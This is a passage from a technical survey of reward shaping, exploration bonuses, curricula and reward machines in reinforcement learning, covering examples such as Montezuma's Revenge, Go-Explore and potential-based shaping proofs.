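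Ng and colleagues also tried a task with a fixed order. As Klassen describes it, the learner must collect four numbered flags in sequence on a grid before going to the goal, with a reward of −1 per step. For their simpler potential, they estimated that each of the five legs takes a fifth of the journey. For a trip estimated at 40 steps, the potential is −36 with no flags and rises by 8 with each flag, to −4 with all four.

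### What happens when an attempt ends

If an attempt stops after T steps, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) remains in the return, and the learner's actions may determine where it stops. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two end states. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Entering the zero-reward state yields 1,000γ, compared with 100 + 10γ for the other, so the learner prefers the wrong state whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

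Grześ solves this by setting the potential to zero wherever an attempt stops, even if it stops because time has run out. The same state can therefore have zero potential in an attempt that ends there and its usual potential in attempts that pass through it. Only removing the extra reward from the final step would not be enough, because the same distortion could arise one step earlier.

In practice, a time limit may do little harm even without this correction. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) studies a navigation task with γ = 0.99 and a limit of 324 steps. At that limit, the leftover term is at most 0.99³²⁴, or about 4%, of the largest potential.

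### In what sense the form is necessary

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any added reward without the potential-based form changes the best policy on at least one task, though it leaves the best policy unchanged on many others.

For example, suppose each click in the eight-button box gives a reward of 0.1 and the food gives 1. The click reward isn't potential-based, because the loop of seven correct presses and a mistake still yields a net reward. But with γ = 0.9, opening the box is worth more than repeating the loop as long as the reward per click is less than about 0.138, so 0.1 is safe. With γ = 0.99, the limit falls to about 0.012, and a click reward of 0.1 would keep the learner from ever opening the box.

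A designer who knows the task completely can do this calculation and use any bonus that passes. The theorem is for designers with less knowledge, and its original version assumed that they know nothing about where actions lead, which is rarely true. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, proved that the form is still necessary when designers know much more, such as that the task is a grid with no jumps between distant squares, but not where the walls are. Their main condition is that, wherever a state can lead to two different places, the learner might be able to choose between them, as far as the designer knows.

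### Shaping as a choice of starting values

For Q-learning, a potential turns out to be another way of choosing the starting values. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, a note that first appeared in 2003, compares two learners. One receives the extra rewards. The other doesn't, but each of its action values starts higher by Φ(s). The amount by which the shaped learner's estimate misses its target can be written in two ways:

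$$r+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)+\gamma\max_b Q(s',b)-Q(s,a)$$

$$=\; r+\gamma\max_b\,[Q(s',b)+\Phi(s')]-[Q(s,a)+\Phi(s)]$$

The second line is the ordinary Q-learning error for a learner whose values are all higher by Φ. Given the same experience, both learners change their values by the same amounts, and the gap between them stays at Φ(s). Since the gap is the same for every action in a state, it doesn't affect which action looks best. Greedy, ε-greedy and softmax learners behave identically under the two arrangements.

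So a potential can do harm in the same way as a bad starting value. Suppose the designer of the eight-button box sets the potential to minus the number of correct presses still needed, which is −8 at the start and −7 after one correct press. A wrong first press leaves the learner at the start, where it receives a reward of 0.9 × (−8) + 8 = 0.8. A greedy learner whose values start at zero now values that button above the others, so it presses it forever. The first press traps the learner this way seven times out of eight, and it then never finds the best policy, which is still to open the box.

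Adding 8 to every potential except the one at the end fixes this. A wrong first press then brings 0 and a correct one 0.9, and the learner finds the food after about 138 presses on average. It then needs more presses to lower values that are now too high. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives how large such a shift should be. Shifting the potentials is useful for neural networks, whose starting values are hard to set directly. If the learner were penalized for every step instead of rewarded at the goal, the correct values would be negative and the original potential would work without a shift.

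### Where the benefit comes from

Potential-based shaping changes every policy's return by the same constant, yet it helps a learner explore. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* explains why for learners that explore with occasional random actions. It measures how hard a task is for such a learner by how easily small random departures from a bad policy reveal a better one. In a task small enough for a table, this measure depends on the reward only through the returns of policies, so shaping cannot change it, and the benefit comes from optimistic starting values instead.

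The paper's example is a tree with H levels where the learner turns left or right at each fork and only one leaf gives a reward. The shaped version adds a reward of 1 for the correct first turn and a penalty of 1 for leaving the correct path after that. If the learner's values start at 0, the value of a wrong turn drops to −1 once tried and the learner avoids it, so it needs a number of attempts roughly proportional to H. If they start at −1, a wrong turn has the same value as an untried one, so the learner needs at least about 2^(H−2) attempts, or 262,144 for 20 levels. Without shaping, a learner whose values start at 0 also needs exponentially many attempts.

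A small reward for every correct turn, by contrast, raises the return of policies that get partway. By the paper's measure, this makes the task much easier for random exploration, regardless of the starting values. But the rewards have to lie along the right path. In a grid version, a trail of small rewards into the wrong corner left the learner about as badly off as no trail. A bonus that is guaranteed not to mislead the learner about which policy is best also cannot make a half-right policy look better than a wholly wrong one over a complete attempt.

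### Same best policy, different speed

*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* shows that shaping can reward a fatal step more than a step toward the goal. In its navigation task, stepping into lava ends the attempt. One of the potentials it analyses is the negative of the straight-line distance to the goal, divided by the longest possible distance. Halfway to the goal, where the potential is −0.5, a step forward earns at most 0.12 in shaping reward, while a step into the lava earns 0.5 because ending the attempt resets the potential to zero. Over a whole attempt, dying and reaching the goal give the same discounted total from shaping, so only the task's own reward distinguishes them.

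Adding 1 to the potential of every state except the terminal ones would change the reward for stepping into the lava from +0.5 to −0.5 and barely change the reward for the step forward. It would also lower the reward for the final step into the goal by 1, so the goal's own reward has to be large enough to offset this.

Even without potentials, rewards that share a best policy can differ greatly in how fast a learner finds it. Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, tested this on a line of 60 states with the goal at one end. Each step gave a reward of −1 and the goal gave a reward of 1. They then made every third state a subgoal with a reward of −0.7 instead of −1. Heading for the goal was still best, but the Q-learner learned more slowly than with no subgoals. When the subgoal rewards rose toward the goal, it learned much faster.

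Sowerby and colleagues explain this by how far ahead the learner has to look. With the constant subgoal reward, heading for the goal is clearly the best choice only when the discount factor is about 0.951 or higher, while with the rising rewards 0.823 is enough. They computed the rising rewards from the behaviour they wanted the learner to end up with, so a designer has to know that behaviour before using the method.

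### Tests on humanoid robots

Most evidence for potential-based shaping comes from grids and other small tasks. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023), Jeon, Heim and colleagues tested it on a simulated MIT Humanoid, a two-legged robot learning to run at commanded speeds. They trained one set of policies on a baseline reward for following the commands smoothly. A second set also got direct bonuses for staying upright, keeping the body at a height of 0.60 metres and holding the legs symmetrically. A third set got the same three terms as potentials instead, so it earned reward when its posture improved and lost reward when its posture got worse.

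Potentials sped up learning only marginally, but they were far less sensitive to the choice of weights than direct bonuses, so the designer did not have to tune the weights carefully. When Jeon and colleagues varied each weight from a tenth of its tuned value to ten times that value, the direct bonuses often dominated learning. A heavy bonus for staying upright was especially harmful, since a running body has to lean and sway. Final reward also varied less across the ten runs with potentials, with a variance of 0.95 compared with 1.9 for direct bonuses.

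The designers picked a target height of 0.60 metres by hand. Robots trained with the direct bonus ran at an average height of 0.596 metres, while those trained with the potential averaged 0.639 metres and earned slightly more baseline reward by running above the target.

Strictly speaking, these runs lacked the guarantee, because Jeon and colleagues left the discount out of the shaping term and used Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which they found made training much more stable. This equals the proper form plus (1 − γ)Φ(s′). With their γ of 0.99, they were in effect adding the direct bonus at a hundredth of its strength, which may be too little to matter.

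Robotics has mostly stayed with direct bonuses. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) reports that rewards for humanoids have often had 20 or more terms, for things like posture and foot placement. It used a much smaller set and still got robust walking, including on real robots. But *FORGE* (2026), another humanoid project, still trains with weighted terms for the timing of steps, the angle of the feet and the path of the hands. For some of these terms, designers would not want a guarantee that the best policy stays the same. A bonus for swinging the arms naturally, for example, is meant to change that policy.

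### Rewards designed by language models

Choosing and weighting all these terms is tedious, and since about 2023 researchers have been using language models to do it. The best-known system, Eureka (2024), has a language model write the reward as code. *STRIDE* (2025) later applied the idea to humanoid walking, and *ROOT* (2026) applied it to robot behaviours that a user specifies. *RDA* (2026) and *WATERFALL* (2026) aim to automate reward design more generally.

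A language model can write the same faulty bonus as a person. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) states that the rewards it generates are not guaranteed to preserve the best policy, because nothing requires them to be potential-based. It considers bonuses given at every step the most dangerous, because they can make delaying the finish yield more reward. A bonus given once per milestone cannot accumulate this way, though it may still favour one route over a better one.

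One remedy is to have the model supply the potential and use the formula to compute the added reward from it. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) does this with a model that can interpret images. The potential can improve during training, since Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko proved in 2012 that the guarantee holds even when the potential changes over time. The terms still cancel if each state's potential has the same value when the learner arrives and when it leaves.

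Other extensions have been less reliable. In 2015, Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues published a way to convert any bonus into a potential-based one. In 2022, Behboudian and colleagues showed that the conversion can still change the best policy, according to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025). They proposed fading the bonus out before training ends, so that the learner finishes on the original reward.

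The formula also does not make a language model's guesses useful. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) takes its potential from a 14-billion-parameter model and notes that a bad potential can slow learning by an arbitrarily large amount by steering exploration toward the wrong states. Its pilot experiment omitted shaping to save computing time, so it does not show whether the paper's own potential helps. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026), in which the learner is itself a language model, uses the potential-based form as a guide for designing rewards for individual proof steps, but claims no guarantee from it.

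## Reaching rare rewards with neural networks and ordered training tasks

Since the mid-2010s, the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* has been the standard test of whether a learner can find rare rewards. The player guides an explorer through a pyramid of connected rooms, collecting keys and jewels and avoiding traps. The player earns the first reward by picking up a key in the first room. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) breaks the route to this key into five parts: go down a ladder, get down a rope, go down a second ladder, jump over a moving skull and climb a third ladder. The player must complete them in that order and loses a life for a bad mistake. The route takes about 70 decisions, according to *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026).

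The chance of getting the key is the product of the chances of the five parts, as with the presses of the eight-button lock. Salimans and Chen report that random play earns a reward about once every half a million steps.

The game can show far too many different pictures for a table of action values, so learners use neural networks. The best-known early example, the deep Q-network (DQN), is a Q-learner that computes its action values from the screen. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) recount in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* that DQN and its first successors did well on many Atari games but could not reliably leave the first room of this one. They doubt that poor exploration was the only cause, because even a random player leaves that room once every few million steps. DQN learns from a memory of recent steps, typically the last million. With random play, this memory would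 contain about two examples of getting the key.

Later learners without any special exploration method could reliably score about 2,500, compared with the human average of 4,753. *Go-Explore* (2019) reports that a standard planning algorithm, which looks ahead, scores 0 because there are too many states to search.

### Bonuses for novelty

One remedy is to reward the learner for reaching unfamiliar situations. The simplest version adds a bonus of 1/√n to the game's reward, where n is the number of times the learner has visited the current state. The bonus is 1 on the first visit and 0.1 on the hundredth. Like optimistic starting values, it encourages the learner to explore new states. Because it shrinks with each visit, the learner earns less and less of it by going around in a loop.

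Counting visits is useless when almost every picture on the screen is slightly different from all the earlier ones. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) therefore introduced the *pseudo-count*. It uses a density model, a program that estimates how probable each picture is, given the pictures so far. Let ρ be the model's probability for a picture and ρ′ its probability after training on that picture once more. If the model were simply counting, and the picture had appeared N times out of n, these would be N/n and (N + 1)/(n + 1). Solving for N gives

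$$\hat N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

If one more look raises the probability from 1% to 1.99%, the picture counts as seen about once. If it rises to only 1.01%, the picture counts as seen about 99 times. A new picture that resembles familiar ones also gets a high count.

DQN with this bonus explored 15 rooms and had a best score of 6,600. According to Burda and colleagues, several follow-ups did about as well but didn't beat it. One of these, *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017), used neural networks as the density model.

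Burda and colleagues' own method, *random network distillation*, uses two neural networks that both take the screen as input, and it doesn't need a density model. The first network has random weights that never change, so its output is arbitrary but always the same for a given picture. The second is trained to predict the first one's output on pictures the learner has seen. The bonus is the second network's prediction error, which is small for pictures similar to those in its training data and large for unfamiliar ones.

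The prediction task is pointless in itself, but it avoids the *noisy-TV problem*. If the learner were instead rewarded for errors in predicting the next screen, it could sit forever in front of a television showing static, which never becomes predictable. Burda and colleagues saw this happen in the game when they used *sticky actions*, a standard setting in which the game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the chosen one. A learner whose bonus came from errors in predicting the next screen's features went back and forth between two rooms, because it could never predict whether the next step would take it through the doorway. It scored 400 on average.

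Random network distillation averaged a score of 8,152 on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 2,497 for the same training algorithm without a bonus. Burda and colleagues believed it was the first method to beat the average human on this game without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. They also trained learners on the bonus alone. In the best setting, four out of five runs reached a score of 6,700 at some point, even though the score was not part of their reward, because getting into new rooms requires keys and picking up keys scores points.

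The novelty return continues into the next game after the learner dies, so a risky jump toward an unseen room is still worth trying. The return from the game's own rewards ends at death, because otherwise the learner could collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat.

Novelty bonuses are less useful when the learner has to give up a reward now for a larger one much later. The first level has four keys and six doors, and each key opens any door but works only once. The last room is behind two locked doors, so the player has to leave two easier doors shut, even though opening them gives an immediate reward. The learner found this plan only rarely, by accident. It also often jumped back and forth over the skull once it had collected everything it had learned to get. Burda and colleagues suggest that such dangerous moments stay novel because they are hard to reach.

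Researchers are still improving these bonuses. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) rewards progress in prediction instead of prediction error. Its learner began scoring on this game within 20 million steps, whereas random network distillation took 50 million.

### Treating failures as successes at other goals

Suppose a robot arm has to push a block to a marked spot. It receives a reward of −1 at every step until the block reaches the spot, and 0 after that. If the block never gets there, every step has the same reward, so the learner can't use the rewards to tell a good push from a bad one.

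A robot that fails to push a block to its goal has still pushed it somewhere, and *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) uses that outcome for learning. The learner's policy takes both the state and the goal as inputs. After a failed attempt, the learner stores the attempt once as it happened and again with a different goal, such as the spot where the block ended up, and recalculates the rewards for the new goal. Under that goal the attempt is a success, so value can spread back from its end in the usual way. *Robotic Lever Manipulation using Hindsight Experience Replay and Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) describes a version in which the learner stores several such copies of each step, with goals picked at random from states it reached later in the same attempt.

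In one simple test, the learner has to flip switches one at a time until they match a given pattern. In *Hindsight policy gradients* (2017), plain DQN learned nothing with 8 or 16 switches, while DQN with hindsight replay learned both tasks. In the original hindsight replay paper, a simulated robot arm learned to push, slide and pick up objects using only this kind of all-or-nothing reward, while plain reinforcement learning failed. The policy for picking up objects also worked on a physical robot without further training.

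Relabelling teaches the learner only about goals it reaches by accident. If a block never leaves the table, the learner gets no examples of blocks in the air. The original experiments avoided this problem in the pick-and-place task by starting some attempts from favourable states. When *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) left out those starts, hindsight replay always failed on that task.

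Hindsight replay also helps only if the designer can describe the goal to the learner. A learner at the eight-button box could become very good at entering any sequence it is given without learning which one opens the box.

### Returning before exploring further

In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) argue that novelty bonuses have two weaknesses. The first is *detachment*, where the learner loses track of a promising area and has little reason to go back because the bonus there has already faded. The second is *derailment*, where the learner must get to a hard-to-reach place before it can explore beyond it, but its random exploratory actions tend to stop it from getting there.

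Their method, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of places it has been and repeats four steps:

1. It picks a saved state, favouring promising ones.
2. It returns to that state, usually by restoring a saved copy of the game.
3. It explores from there, in Atari games with up to 100 mostly random actions.
4. It saves any state that is new, and replaces an old entry if it has found a better way to the same place.

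To keep the archive small, Go-Explore shrinks each screen to a coarse grey image and treats states with the same image as one place.

The eight-button lock illustrates how much this can reduce the number of presses. Suppose a learner can save and restore its position in the version where a wrong press sends it back to the start. It repeatedly picks a saved position at random, restores it and makes one random press. Even this crude rule finds the food after 288 presses on average, compared with 19.2 million without saving. The archive works so well because the learner can observe its progress. In the original box, where mistakes stay hidden until the eighth press, the archive would fill with millions of press sequences that all look equally promising.

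In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the exploration phase found routes worth 24,758 points on average. Each route is a fixed list of actions that would fail if the game changed slightly, so a second phase uses the routes as demonstrations to train a policy with sticky actions. The resulting policies averaged 43,791 points. On *Pitfall!*, where earlier methods had scored nothing under the same conditions, the policies averaged 6,954 points, slightly more than the average human.

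Scores were far higher when Ecoffet and colleagues used some knowledge of the game, defining places by level, room, position and keys held. The average on *Montezuma's Revenge* was then 1,731,645, above the human record of 1.2 million. A variant that used the same knowledge but returned to places by playing, instead of restoring saved games, averaged 97,728.

In another test, a simulated robot arm received a reward only for putting an object on a particular shelf. PPO found no reward in a billion frames. A learner with a count-based bonus found none either, even though it used the same description of places as Go-Explore and got extra rewards for touching the object. Go-Explore found ways to reach all four shelves, and the policies trained on them succeeded in 99% of trials.

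### Where the test stands in 2026

The best result without game-specific knowledge comes from Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*. Their search runs many copies of the game at once. Each copy repeats a mostly fixed random action for a short burst. Copies that lose a life restart from the surviving copy with the highest score, and ties go to the one whose screen is least familiar, as measured by random network distillation. After a second training phase like Go-Explore's, the policies averaged 196,312 on *Montezuma's Revenge* and 101,972 on *Pitfall!*, with sticky actions. The second phase used far more frames than the search, so finding the rewards was now the cheaper part. (Mhammedi and Cohan also had to add a rule to stop the search from exploiting a newly discovered bug in *Montezuma's Revenge*.)

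This method depends on restoring saved games. Learners that have to play one game from the start, as a person does, are still much weaker. Lintunen and Machado's learner, Wayfarer, discovers *options*, which are skills such as "go right and down the ladder" that it can choose in a single decision. It can reach the first key by combining a handful of options, which takes far fewer correct choices than 70 separate actions. Wayfarer did better on this game than the three learners it was compared with, but humans did at least as well, and none of the four learners scored above zero on *Pitfall!*.

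Language models can now win some very long games, but they start with a great deal of knowledge. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won NetHack, a notoriously difficult dungeon game, on its third attempt, with access to the game's source code. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model needed fewer actions than the typical successful human on 96.0% of levels in the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games. Neither result measures how quickly a learner without such knowledge would find a rare reward.

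### Starting near the goal

The second phase of both Go-Explore and Mhammedi and Cohan's method comes from Salimans and Chen, who developed it to learn from a human demonstration. The learner first starts in front of the key, where a single jump earns the reward. Once it can do this consistently, it starts halfway up the last ladder, then in front of the skull, then on the rope, and so on back to the normal start of the game. Some animal trainers use the same order, teaching the last act of a chain first.

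This saves time in the same way as teaching the eight-button box backwards. If each of the five parts of the route has a 1 in 10 chance of succeeding by luck, a learner that starts at the beginning needs 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 100,000 attempts on average. If the starting point instead moves back one part at a time, the learner needs an average of 10 attempts for each part, or 50 in total.

Salimans and Chen checked this on a simple lock with two actions per state, where the wrong action sends the learner back to the start. A learner that always starts from the beginning needs about 2ᴺ random steps to find the reward at the end of N states. If its starting point is first placed near the end and then gradually moved back, it needs about N² steps, because it has to learn N actions and each attempt takes up to N steps. For N = 20, that is about a million steps compared with 400. They measured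 the same exponential and quadratic growth with a policy-gradient learner.

The method changes only where attempts begin, so it adds no bonus that could make riding in circles worthwhile.

On *Montezuma's Revenge*, Salimans and Chen recorded one demonstration that scored 71,500 points, using a tool that let them rewind after mistakes. They started the learner earlier in the demonstration whenever at least 20% of its attempts matched or beat the demonstration's score from the current starting point. After two weeks of training on 128 graphics processors, covering about 50 billion frames, the learner scored 74,500. It picked up more diamonds than the demonstration and used a key that reappears after a while, which Salimans and Chen had not known.

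Starting from demonstration states gave hardly any benefit unless the starting point moved gradually backward through the demonstration. On hard games, it was also crucial to adjust the pace of this movement to the learner's success.

However, the policy was fragile, and its average score fell to 10,000 when it was tested with sticky actions, which had not been used in training. The method also worked much less well on *Pitfall!* and *Gravitar*. Salimans and Chen could complete only one full run, so they could not measure how reliable the method was. Go-Explore later addressed the fragility by using sticky actions throughout this phase of training, and it gave the learner ten demonstrations instead of one.

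This approach doesn't require a demonstration. In 2017, Carlos Florensa and colleagues applied it to robots with a program that generates the starting points automatically. According to Salimans and Chen, the program takes random actions from the current starting states and keeps the new states that have the right level of difficulty. If the first starting states are at the goal, later ones gradually spread outward from it.

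### When a harder task undoes earlier learning

A backward curriculum works only if the designer can start the learner partway through the task. An animal trainer often can't do this, but can begin by rewarding the first action alone, then the first two, and so on. In this forward curriculum, each new level can damage what the learner already knows.

*Reinforcement Learning Neural Turing Machines* (2015) trained neural networks with an external memory on tasks they could not solve without a curriculum, except for the shortest sequences. Raising the difficulty several times in quick succession consistently made learning fail, so the program had to wait at least 100 updates after each increase.

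Tong, Murthy and Reddy (2025), in *Adaptive algorithms for shaping behavior*, explain why this can happen. Their simulated student has to perform N correct actions in order, and the attempt ends without a reward at the first mistake. A teacher chooses a level k, and at that level the student receives the reward after the first k correct actions. The teacher sees only whether each attempt succeeded. The student's chance of acting correctly at step i is

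$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(q_i+\varepsilon)}}$$

Here qᵢ is the learned value of the correct action, which starts at zero, and ε is the student's innate tendency to choose that action. If the student begins with K equally likely actions, ε is −ln(K − 1). For eight buttons, ε is about −1.95, which gives a 1/8 chance of choosing correctly. An untrained student with ε = −2 has about a 12% chance of being right at each step, so it would get ten steps right about once in 1.7 billion attempts.

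When the student learns a level, value spreads backward from the reward, as in Q-learning. Suppose the student has mastered five actions and the teacher now requires six. The student performs the first five correctly but usually gets the sixth wrong and receives no reward. The fifth action therefore loses value, then the fourth, and so on back to the first. Tong and colleagues call this an *extinction wave*, and it can continue long after the few failures that caused it.

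Whether the student recovers depends on how soon it finds the new action. If it has a 15% chance of choosing that action before training on it, it fails about 6 times on average before its first success. With a 5% chance, it fails 19 times. If each failure cut the fifth action's value by a tenth, about 55% of the value would be left in the first case and 14% in the second. As the values fall, the student also reaches the sixth step less often, so it has fewer chances to find the right action.

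Tong and colleagues first tested an incremental teacher, which raises the level by one whenever the student's success rate is high enough and never lowers it. This teacher worked when ε was well above −1.7, which gives an untrained student about a 15% chance of taking each new action. Below that value, it failed abruptly, and the student forgot its earlier actions and stopped making progress. By this standard, the teacher could manage six equally likely buttons (16.7%) but not seven (14.3%) or eight. The exact limit probably depends on details of the simulated student, so 15% is not a general rule for animals or other programs.

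A backward curriculum on the same task should avoid most of this damage. After the start moves back, the new action comes first, and a mistake ends the attempt before the student reaches the actions it already knows. The mistake therefore doesn't change the values of those actions, at least in a learner that stores each value separately.

### A teacher that goes back to easier levels

To find out what a good teacher would do, Tong and colleagues treated teaching as a planning problem. Their program keeps many guesses about the student's current values, innate tendency and learning rate, and updates them after each set of attempts. It then simulates possible lessons to choose the next level. The program repeatedly went back to easier levels, especially after a lot of unlearning, and raised the difficulty again once the student had recovered.

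This planner needs a great deal of computation, so they turned its behaviour into a simple adaptive rule. The rule uses the student's estimated success rate, in which recent attempts count more, and the change in that rate:

- If the success rate is high enough, raise the level.
- If it is lower but the student is still improving, stay at the same level.
- If the success rate is dropping significantly, lower the level.

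An automatic search chose the exact cut-offs. Some existing training procedures also lower the difficulty, but they do so when the success rate falls below a fixed limit. The adaptive rule responds to the change in the rate, so it can keep a student at the same level when the student's success rate is low but rising.

On a ten-step sequence, the adaptive rule did about as well as the planner, including where the incremental teacher failed. Both did much better than four earlier methods, which give the student whichever level it is improving on fastest. With ε = −3, which gives an untrained student a chance of about 5%, the planner needed too much computation to run, but the adaptive rule still worked. It also worked when some steps were harder than others.

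Tong and colleagues then used the same rule, without retuning it, to train neural networks on two navigation tasks. In the first, the learner had to follow a winding, broken odour trail and received a reward only at the far end. It never got a reward when trained only on the hardest of the six levels. The adaptive rule did better than both the incremental teacher and random choice of levels. The incremental teacher did not fail completely here, but its student forgot more and spent longer at the hardest level. The results were similar in the second task, in which the learner had to find the source of occasional cues. The comparisons used 5 runs for the first task and 15 for the second.

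A trainer can sometimes also choose how much to increase the difficulty at each step. Very small increases waste time on checking whether the student is ready, and large ones can stall its learning. An extended version of the rule adjusts both the difficulty level and the size of each increase, and it beat the incremental teacher on hard tasks whose difficulty can be set to any degree.

All of these students were simulated. Tong and colleagues suggest trying the rule on laboratory animals, such as mice that learn to run along a virtual corridor. This training can take weeks or months, and experimenters often have to go back to an easier stage when a mouse gets confused. They currently use their judgement to decide when to do this.

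## Tasks with required sequences and penalties for mistakes

In every version of the eight-button box so far, the learner could remember its presses in the current attempt. Suppose instead that it sees only the box, which looks the same after every press. Its policy is then a single set of eight probabilities, one per button, that it uses for every press, and its chance of opening the box is their product. Because the probabilities add up to 1, the product is largest when each is 1/8. The best policy therefore opens the box once in 16.8 million attempts, as often as a beginner pressing at random.

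The learner can't tell the fourth press from the fifth, and the right button for the fourth is wrong for the fifth, so more experience can't help. The Q-learning theorem doesn't cover this case, because the reward also depends on earlier presses, which the learner can't see.

### Adding memory of progress

The usual fix is to add a record of progress to what the learner sees. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) describes a systematic way to do this. In its main example, a robot on a grid has to fetch coffee and then take it to an office without stepping on any decorations. Which way the robot should go in a corridor depends on whether it already has the coffee, and its position doesn't show this.

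A *reward machine* is a short list of stages, with rules for moving between them and for paying rewards. The coffee task needs three stages:

| Current stage | Event | Next stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee | Robot reaches the coffee | Has coffee | 0 |
| No coffee | Robot breaks a decoration | Finished | 0 |
| Has coffee | Robot reaches the office | Finished | 1 |
| Has coffee | Robot breaks a decoration | Finished | 0 |

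Any other event leaves the stage as it is and pays nothing. The designer also has to supply a program that detects the events.

If a robot observes only its position, the reward for entering the office is sometimes 1 and sometimes 0, and the robot cannot tell why. If the state includes both the position and the stage, the reward depends only on the current state and action, so Q-learning's convergence guarantee applies. The table is then twice as large, because it needs a set of action values for each of the two unfinished stages.

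A reward machine for the original eight-button box needs 16 stages: eight for having made 0 to 7 correct presses and no mistakes, seven for having made a mistake and 1 to 7 presses in total, and one for the end. Without it, the learner has to distinguish about 2.4 million lists of presses. The machine makes the task easier partly because a learner that sees the stage finds out about each mistake at once, as it would from a click. Only someone who knows the combination can build the machine, but Toro Icarte and colleagues argue that somebody usually has to program the reward anyway, so there is little reason to hide the program's structure from the learner.

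Reward machines can describe sequences, loops, conditions and steps that may come in either order. They can't count without limit, because they have finitely many stages. Designers can also write such tasks in *temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about time. The coffee task is

$$\Diamond(\text{coffee}\wedge\Diamond\,\text{office})\;\wedge\;\Box\,\neg\,\text{broken}$$

where ◇ means "at some point", □ means "always" and ¬ means "not". Programs can translate many formulas of this kind into reward machines.

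### What reward machines gained in experiments

A learner with memory can in principle learn an ordered task, but the reward may still be too rare for it to find. Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore also used the reward machine to speed up learning, and they compared their methods with ordinary learners that were also told the current stage of the task.

Their most successful method uses each step to update the learner's values for every stage of the task. Suppose the robot enters the office before it has any coffee. An ordinary learner finds out only that this brings no reward. This method also uses the machine's rules to work out what reward the same step would have brought with coffee, and updates the values for that stage too. When the robot eventually finds the coffee, the learner already has some information about how to reach the office. The idea resembles hindsight replay, but it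 substitutes a different stage instead of a different goal. With tabular Q-learning, the method keeps the usual convergence guarantee.

Another method learns a separate skill for each move between stages, plus a policy for choosing among the skills. It often learned faster at first but settled on worse behaviour, because each skill learns to finish its own part as soon as possible. For example, the coffee skill goes to the nearest coffee even if a more distant one is closer to the office.

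Both methods beat the ordinary learners in all the experiments, which included crafting tasks on a grid and a simulated box of moving balls that the learner had to touch in order of colour. The gap was especially large for a simulated running robot with six joints. It had to run between two points as often as possible in 1,000 steps and earned a reward only for each full lap. The robot averaged 9 laps when it shared experience between stages, and about 6 when it learned separate skills, because it then ran past each turning point at full speed. An ordinary learner was no better than a random policy after 30 million steps.

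When the robot instead had to pass five points in order and earned the large reward only at the last, separate skills worked best. With them, the robot reached the end in under 90 steps, while sharing experience was unreliable. A robot that never reaches the last point earns no reward in any imagined stage, so it has little to share.

### Preferences that no reward can express

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that, without added memory, some tasks cannot be captured by rewards that depend only on the present state and action, or also on the next state. For these tasks, no choice of reward values makes the acceptable behaviours earn more reward than the unacceptable ones.

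A version of their simplest example has two rooms, with buttons A and B in each. The learner presses one button in the first room and then one in the second. The designer wants it to press different buttons and doesn't mind which comes first, so AB and BA are acceptable and AA and BB are not. Let the rewards be x_A and x_B in the first room, and y_A and y_B in the second. Then

$$(x_A+y_B)+(x_B+y_A)=(x_A+y_A)+(x_B+y_B)$$

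The left side is the total return of the acceptable behaviours, and the right side is the total return of the unacceptable ones. The two totals are always equal, so AB and BA can't both have higher returns than AA and BB. If the designer makes AB and BA tie for best, AA and BB tie with them. Discounting doesn't change this, since it only multiplies both y's by γ.

If the state in the second room includes the button the learner pressed in the first, a reward of 1 for pressing the other button solves the problem. A designer who is satisfied with AB alone can reward A in the first room and B in the second, without adding memory. The theorem therefore matters most to designers who want to allow either order. Abel and colleagues also give the example of a learner that should always move in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is.

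They proved similar limits for rankings of whole policies and of *trajectories*, the sequences of states and actions that make up an attempt. They also gave a method that finds a suitable reward if one exists and otherwise reports that none does. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the environment and of the task description, but it requires a complete description of the environment. The designer may need this information, because a task can be expressible in each of two environments even when no single reward works in both.

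In experiments that drew sets of acceptable policies at random for environments with a handful of states and actions, nearly every setting produced some sets that no ordinary reward could express. Random sets are probably a poor guide to what designers want, though. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) looks at more natural classes of task, such as balancing several objectives or avoiding risk, and derives the exact conditions under which an ordinary reward can express them.

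### When quitting pays more than the goal

A reward that can express a task may still favour the wrong behaviour because of how its penalties add up. A step penalty can make exploration much faster, as Koenig and Simmons showed, but it can also change which policy is best.

Suppose every step costs 1. A goal worth 10 is 20 steps away, and a pit that costs 5 and ends the attempt is 2 steps away. Without discounting, the returns are

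$$10-20=-10 \qquad\text{and}\qquad -5-2=-7$$

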